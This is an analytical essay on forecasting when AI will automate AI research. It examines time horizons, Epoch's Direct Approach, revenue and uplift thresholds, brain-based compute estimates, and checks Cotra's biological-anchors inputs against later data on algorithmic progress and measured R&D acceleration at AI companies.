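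Measurements could narrow that range. Suppose trials had found that AI sped up research by a factor of 1.25 in January 2025 and 1.6 in January 2026, and that effective compute had grown 13-fold in between. By Amdahl's law, the share of research automated would have risen from 20% to 37.5%. That would make 1/v about 2.9, close to the middle of Kwa's range. Two good trials a year apart would be enough to replace the guess, but only if automation follows a logistic curve.

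### Time horizons and one sensitive parameter

The AI Futures Model is much more sensitive because of how it uses time horizons. An AI system's 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

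To turn this trend into a date for the Automated Coder, the modellers have to assume what horizon would be enough and how the trend will continue. The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes relative to the last. At 1, the trend is exponential. Below 1, each doubling takes less compute than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute. METR reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, switching to an exponential trend moved the forecast from 2029 to 2034.

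A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes four months, each later doubling takes a fixed multiple as long as the one before, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Horizon that is enough | Each doubling takes 0.9 times as long | Same time | 1.1 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 100 working years | 31 months | 56 months | 112 months |

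At 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so the threshold makes little difference. At 1.1, raising the threshold from one year to a hundred adds almost six years. The two guesses interact, so a sensitivity test that changes only one of them understates the uncertainty.

The case for a value below 1 rests on the definition of a horizon. If an AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which it fails half the time, so its horizon must be infinite. In a discussion on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a commenter objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system. Its horizon could grow from 10 years to 10,000 and beyond without becoming infinite, even if people could no longer measure it, just as the commenter can't tell a chess engine rated 3300 from one rated 3700. The commenter may well be right about absolute limits, but the horizon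 in the model depends on a comparison with people, and an AI doesn't need unlimited ability to outperform people at every length. The argument from the definition supports faster-than-exponential growth at some point, but it doesn't establish whether that growth starts at a horizon of one day or one century.

Recent data provide limited evidence about this parameter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But an acceleration caused by one new kind of model could be a single step up rather than the steady shortening of doubling times that the parameter describes.

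Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this parameter's value, and so left horizons out of the smaller model.

### Replacing an analogy with a measurement

Forecasters can use data on AI itself instead of assuming ignorance or borrowing a number. They have tried this with prediction errors, time horizons, revenue and uplift. Each of these gives a trend, but none shows where on the trend AI becomes able to automate research. Forecasters have to choose that threshold themselves, and the choice often reintroduces the comparison with people.

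Some forecasts have to define their threshold in terms of people, such as a forecast of when AI will replace human programmers. The comparison becomes an analogical input when a modeller assumes that an AI which matches people on one measure can also do everything else those people can do. For example, an AI with a one-year horizon on METR's tasks may not be able to plan a year-long software project, notice when it is going wrong and explain it to colleagues, though a person who can finish such a project usually can.

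Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's writing from a human expert's. If the judge can't tell them apart within the length of a scientific paper, the method counts the model as able to do science. An average paper is about 5,600 tokens, and Epoch AI used that length as an anchor for a threshold between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (80% interval).

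The calculation starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which gives a model's average prediction error for each token. Part of the error is unavoidable because text is partly random. The rest measures how far the model's writing differs from human writing. An ideal judge collects evidence from this difference token by token, so halving it doubles the amount of text needed. Human judges need more text than an ideal judge, by a "slowdown factor" with a median of 53. Then:

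text an ideal judge must need = threshold length / slowdown factor

With the exponents Epoch AI used, the avoidable error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Reducing it tenfold takes 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, or about three million times as much. Setting the threshold at ten papers instead of one therefore raises the compute requirement by that much, and so does a tenfold error in the slowdown factor.

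Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested this on the interactive version of the model, which then had a median of 2033 for transformative AI. Raising the threshold tenfold moved the median to 2057. Assuming human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction made much less difference, because the model already assumes that training runs up to 10^25 FLOP were not enough. The forecast was also sensitive to the measured part of the model. When Convergence Analysis reran a related version with a corrected scaling law, the median moved from 2054 to 2044 and the compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP.

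Epoch AI's Direct Approach relies on an analogy between writing like a scientist and being able to do a scientist's work, rather than on a comparison with the brain. Epoch calls the slowdown factor perhaps the model's most subjective parameter. It took this and four other inputs from internal polls, and borrowed its baseline rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision. It also treated the method's result as an upper bound, and lowered the compute requirements by moving each one two sevenths of the way towards 10^25 on a log scale, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. Its published forecast has a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

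Time horizons measure the difficulty of AI tasks in human working time, so the analogy is in the unit itself. Equal steps on this scale need not be equally difficult for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human times with the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

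The horizon also depends on the kind of task and the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have a 50% reliability horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% reliability horizon of only hours or days. On other work, the time a task takes humans may not indicate whether AIs can do it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reported. Because the horizon varies with reliability, the older method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* set both for its superhuman coder, which makes the assumption clearer but adds another guess.

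In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one year. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so mainly because a single new model had been so impressive, which is thin evidence for the change. The lower threshold removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, or about six months at a four-month doubling time.

Measuring the trend is also getting more difficult. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that METR had to guess how long many of them take humans, and that the best models solve nearly all the tasks. METR had added much longer tasks by November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still found that capabilities were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving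 rapidly*, 2026).

**Revenue.** The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model fits the leading AI company's revenue to a general index of AI capability. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The modellers then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Basing that guess on programmers' pay would again measure AI's value by human work. Pay may also be a poor guide to revenue, because prices depend on competition as well as ability, and a company may earn most of its revenue from work other than coding. If revenue grows sixfold a year, within the modellers' range of 5- to 7-fold, a tenfold error in the guess moves the forecast date of the Automated Coder by about 15 months.

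Coding uplift depends least on the analogy because, like the Automated Coder milestone, it concerns real coding work at AI companies. It still uses human programmers as the baseline, but it doesn't require assuming that success on tests carries over to real work.

The choice of threshold also matters less for uplift than for time horizons. Kokotajlo put the threshold at an uplift of 20, while the full model gives 32 in the median case. If the excess over 1 doubles every five months, uplift takes three and a half months to rise from 20 to 32. For time horizons, going from a threshold of one month to one of a hundred years takes ten doublings, or about 41 months at the recent rate.

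Today's uplift, however, is surprisingly uncertain. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, different starting points give the following waits:

| Uplift today | Basis | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's trial | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's trial | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR (2026) considers its trial results a likely lower bound on the speedup from AI. Developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. The study also paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the original one. Surveys probably overstate the speedup. Respondents to one by METR (2026) reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by a median of only 1.4 to 2.

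Respondents to the same survey put the value of their work with AI at 1.3 times the baseline for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, so the excess over 1 was doubling about every seven months. But they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. Extrapolating the first two figures exponentially therefore contradicts the respondents' own forecast.

Output data don't rely on self-reports, but interpreting them requires a formula. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's total output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. This estimate uses standard economic models to get from code to research output, so it still depends on the borrowed production formulas.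 Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

METR has since examined AI research at Anthropic directly, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders who replace an analogy with this measurement therefore have to trust METR's reading of the evidence. Cotra, who once based her forecast on a comparison with the brain, now reasons from the measured acceleration. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) includes an extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, which holds only if the acceleration compounds, and no measurement of current speed can establish that it will.

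### Agreement between the methods

In August 2026, forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence for those dates. But the same three people chose the thresholds and growth rates for all of them. They acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

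Their overall forecasts also show why medians aren't enough. These include adjustments for factors outside the model.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians are 26 months apart, but the 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. More measurements of current AI have brought the early dates close together but have not settled how likely the trends are to fail.

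### Discard or discount

When no measurement is available, forecasters disagree about what to do with an analogy that looks weak. Some would discard it, because they think a number without a justified link to AI is no better than a random one, and giving it a small weight only makes the error smaller. There is also rarely any evidence for choosing that weight. In their view, it is more honest to leave the range wide, which shows readers that nobody knows the answer.

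The other option is to discount the analogy, since it still provides weak evidence. A modeller who is unsure how to convert brain computation into AI computation should widen the range. If the modeller doubts that the comparison is relevant at all, they should give it partial weight and put the remaining weight on an ignorance prior.

These choices affect the three-input forecast differently. In the table, "widened" extends the requirement by two orders of magnitude at each end, and "half weight" uses the ignorance prior with the 10^47 ceiling in half of the runs.

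| Treatment of the brain estimates | Years to full automation (10th, 50th, 90th percentile) | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 2.5, 5.0, 9.3 | 4% | 8% |
| Widened | 1.0, 5.0, 10.7 | 20% | 13% |
| Half weight | 2.2, 6.0, 14.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Discarded | 1.7, 8.5, 18.2 | 12% | 41% |

Widening the brain estimates makes very early dates more likely than discarding them does, even though widening sounds more cautious. The widened estimates keep the requirement within ten orders of magnitude of today's compute, while the ignorance prior spreads the same probability over seventeen. Giving the brain estimates half weight keeps the median near the original and mostly adds late dates. The exact weight doesn't matter much. The median is 5.4 years when the brain estimates get 75% of the weight and 7.0 years when they get 25%.

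For the compute requirement, discounting the brain estimates seems better than discarding them. Discarding them leaves a median that depends on another analogy, the ceiling from evolution, which is a weaker guide to what engineers would need. It would be odd to reject the brain as irrelevant and then accept a delay of three and a half years from an estimate based on nematodes. Discarding makes more sense for an input like the exponent for parallel research, where no source fact supports the value, so there is nothing to discount. In both cases, the run without the input is still worth publishing because it shows how much the analogy contributed.

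Under every treatment in the table, full automation within ten years is more likely than not, with a probability between 59% and 92%. On a log-uniform prior, the ceiling would have to be above about 5 × 10^49 FLOP for the probability to fall below 50%. But this result depends on measured growth continuing at between half and one and a half times its present rate. At Cotra's 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the probability is only 33%, even with the brain estimates kept.

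Claims about the length of takeoff are less robust. The chance that AI goes from 20% of tasks to all of them in under a year is 2% with the borrowed gap. With both inputs replaced, it is 22% under the higher ceiling and 30% under the lower one. A government that wants to know whether it would have at least a year to respond would find the first estimate reassuring and the other two, which assume ignorance about the inputs, worrying. It can't determine which is right from the growth rate of effective compute.

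## Checking the inputs against what happened

In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so it is too early to judge her date. But years of data now exist for several of the inputs, and they show where much of the delay in her forecast came from.

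### The error in algorithmic progress

In his February 2026 review of the biological anchors report, Scott Alexander finds most of its premises sound. More compute did drive progress, and Cotra came close on chip prices and company spending, though she left out the growing length of training runs, which also makes each run more expensive. Alexander mainly blames her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. They became about 200% more efficient a year, a threefold improvement. The comparison comes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked the inputs of Davidson's takeoff model against Epoch AI's data.

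The assumed rate comes mainly from the image-classifier study, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 system. The best needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. Across all six, the compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra also looked at software for linear programming, where the time to solve a standard set of problems had halved every 13 months. She then slowed the rate to one halving about every 2.5 years, or 32% a year. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative system that nobody has trained.

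On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between the assumed and the observed rate, and the image-classifier data explain the other 70%. Alexander points to later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The image-classifier data were accurate for matching AlexNet, an easy task with little room left for improvement, but the forecast needed the rate for frontier AI, which still had plenty of room.

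Cotra had considered her hardware price forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", but these held up much better. The blogger Nostalgebraist came close to finding the error. He argued that the whole report depended on Moore's law continuing, and mentioned almost in passing that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers.

### Was the compute requirement wrong too?

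One reply to Alexander is that the requirement Cotra borrowed from biology could also have been far too high. Estimating it was the hardest part of the forecast, and a model with the right growth rate still gives the wrong date if the requirement is wrong.

Correcting one input at a time is one way to compare the two explanations. The table uses the earlier calculation with Cotra's medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP and a spending limit of 1% of US output. It starts from Grok 4's training run in 2025 and applies each rate of algorithmic progress from 2020.

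| Change to Cotra's inputs | Requirement becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, as in the image-classifier study | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year, as observed | 2032 |
| Requirement 10 times lower | 2041 |
| Requirement 100 times lower | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year and requirement 100 times lower | 2030 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by 13 years. To get the same result by changing only the requirement, Cotra would have had to lower it more than 20,000-fold. This supports Alexander's diagnosis of why the forecast was late, but it doesn't show that the requirement was right. No observed value for the requirement exists, so no row uses one.

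Reruns of Davidson's model lead to the same conclusion. Crox got a date of 2030 using Epoch AI's growth figures. The AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that the model had originally predicted AGI in 2040, and that newer data on compute and algorithms moved its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. These reruns changed the growth data but kept a requirement that came from Cotra's brain-based estimates. Alexander finds the 2030 date encouraging because it matches current expectations, but this is weak support because those expectations are also forecasts.

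The two explanations also overlap. Since 2024, reasoning models have improved results by spending more computation on each answer. Alexander considers this gain too small to explain much of Cotra's error, and it affected something she wasn't measuring. But a modeller could record it as either faster algorithmic progress or a lower training requirement, and the forecast date would be the same. Data on what AI can do today don't show which input to correct.

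One number borrowed from the brain has already failed a direct test. A human brain is estimated to perform 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime. Training Google's PaLM took three times that in 2022, and training Grok 4 took 500 times the brain's total. Neither model transformed the world, so matching the brain's lifetime computation was not enough with the algorithms developers had. The estimate of the brain's computation could still be correct, because a child may learn far more from each operation than these models do.

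Cotra expected this failure, and her adjusted lifetime median was 10^28 FLOP. It is less clear whether developers have passed that figure. Grok 4's training run is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms if algorithms have become 20 times as efficient since then. If efficiency tripled every year, that would have taken under three years. However, Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for hypotheses with low compute requirements because she thought they left less room for improvement.

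### Other forecasters' inputs

If Cotra's numbers were unusually poor guesses, other forecasters should have done better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had strong records on other questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, took the tournament's forecasts for the price of computing, spending on the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training image classifiers, and put them into Cotra's model. Cotra's own inputs gave a 46% chance that the requirement would be affordable by 2050. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100.

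The superforecasters therefore changed the forecast in the wrong direction, using inputs that had nothing to do with brains. The tournament's participants made their forecasts two years after Cotra made hers, but by 2023 Epoch AI's estimates already contradicted some of their forecasts for the end of 2024. The question about algorithms also measured improvements in training against AlexNet. The number came from different people but still described image classifiers, so the comparison could not have exposed Cotra's largest error.

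More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but experts underestimated it too. Most forecasters expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September 2026.

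Todd explains his early misses by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That explanation involves no analogy. The AI Futures modellers also had to correct a measured trend. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland his to 4.5.

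Some forecasts were too slow, but the *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted unusually rapid progress and was too fast for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

### A surprise for the AI Futures Model

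The most recent test concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. METR interviewed Anthropic staff and examined about 11 weeks of the company's internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

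Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period and 1.3 to 3 times as the plausible range for the speed-up. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which shows a speed-up of about 1.9 times. That estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. METR had stronger evidence, which Anthropic redacted, but much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

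METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That figure is consistent with a doubling in the speed of progress, with AI accounting for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for METR's acceleration range of 1.3 to 3.

In August, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" in their forecasts after improving the model and its evidence. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. The model's forecast was probably too slow, but the evidence against it is weaker than the 4% suggests, because the true speed-up could be well below 1.7-fold.

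The August forecast may have started from a description of AI companies that was already out of date, which could explain some of the surprise. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in both the parameters and the structure of the model, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. The first possible cause they name is coding by AI close to the Automated Coder level. This part of the model combines estimates of current AI with the economists' CES formula and a substitution parameter of −2. Under that formula, making 80% of coding tasks free raises coding output 11-fold, 90% raises it 32-fold and 95% raises it 89-fold.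 A small mistake about how much coding AI can do would therefore have a large effect, and so would a mistake in the substitution parameter. If coding is the cause, the error could be in the first input, which is measured, or the second, which is borrowed.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

METR's estimate can also test a borrowed parameter, the exponent on research labour. Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress.

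In this calculation, AI speeds up only software. If software normally supplies between half and two thirds of the growth in effective compute, software progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double that growth. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, so she used a Cobb–Douglas form that weights the two equally. The labour speed-up is then the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. She raised the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

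The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because the 10 depends on giving labour an exponent of one half. But the calculation can be reversed to estimate the exponent. If labour uplift is 12 and software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the exponent is between 0.37 and 0.44, ignoring the rising difficulty of research. That is just above the top of Kwa's range (0.35) and inside Forethought's (0.15 to 0.6). If staff overestimate their uplift, as people in METR's earlier study did, the true exponent is higher. One company's redacted data isn't enough to settle the value, but before 2026 there was hardly any evidence from AI research to test it against.

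### The revised forecasts for 2027

The authors of the November revision now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They used several methods:

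| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating the gain in research speed per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Simple model by Davidson, assuming that software progress alone can accelerate | Sometime in 2027 |
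| Extrapolating the labour uplift that staff report | Mid 2028 |

Most of these rows use data from Anthropic, directly or through METR, so misjudging the company's progress would affect several of them at once.

The first row is also weak because keeping only the runs that match the new evidence discards more than 96% of the simulated histories, even with Kokotajlo's settings. The remaining runs use values at the edges of the parameter ranges, which the modellers had considered unlikely, and they still use the equations that may have caused the miss. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later, because it implies slower growth than is typical of the runs that match only the November figure. The forecast should carry less weight than its precise date suggests, because one more rough data point shifts it.

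### Evidence from Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own research in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, a few weeks before METR's assessment. According to Decrypt that month (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

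On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two accounts may be compatible. Under Jones's law, a lab needs more and more effort to keep a steady pace, and AI could supply much of the increase without any visible acceleration. Alternatively, Google's progress may have sped up during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely.

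The speed-up may differ between Anthropic and Google, in which case a model with one speed-up for the leading company will fit one of them badly. The results are also hard to compare because each company has its own internal index and METR examined only Anthropic.

Data on the work AI does inside companies also raise doubts about time horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the horizons that benchmark scores imply at 80% reliability with the length of tasks AI completes at OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold difference is about 20 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. These findings are strong evidence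 against reading benchmark horizons as the length of real projects AI can do, but weaker evidence against a research speed-up, since AI could help a great deal by doing many short tasks quickly.

### How much the record says about borrowed inputs

This record does not show that measured inputs are worse than borrowed ones, because the two have not been tested in the same way. The algorithmic rate failed and most of the biological estimates have not been refuted, but every year brings new data on growth rates, while a compute requirement can only be shown to be too low until somebody builds the system. If Cotra's requirement is too high, nothing observed so far would have revealed it directly.

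There are also too few results to estimate how often a class of inputs fails. Three of the four main components of Cotra's forecast did not come from biology. Of these, chip prices and spending roughly held up, and algorithmic progress did not. Suppose each such input has the same unknown chance of failing badly, with the same prior as in the rule of succession. One failure in three then gives a 90% interval for that chance of about 10% to 75%. Even this wide interval assumes that the three inputs fail independently. Many of the misses since 2022 share a cause, AI improving faster than people expected, so counting each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence.

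The date transformative AI arrives will be a better test of the borrowed requirement. If algorithmic progress has been threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's units. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest runs will reach about 10^31 FLOP in 2027 and 2 × 10^34 in 2030. Her medium-horizon median would then be about 2,000 times too high if transformative AI arrives in 2027, and correct to within a factor of two if it arrives in 2030.

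A close match would still only weakly support the method. Cotra's three neural-network medians are 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, which the largest runs would reach in about 2028, 2030 and 2033. If transformative AI arrived at any point in that period, one of the three medians would be within a factor of about 20 of the compute it took.
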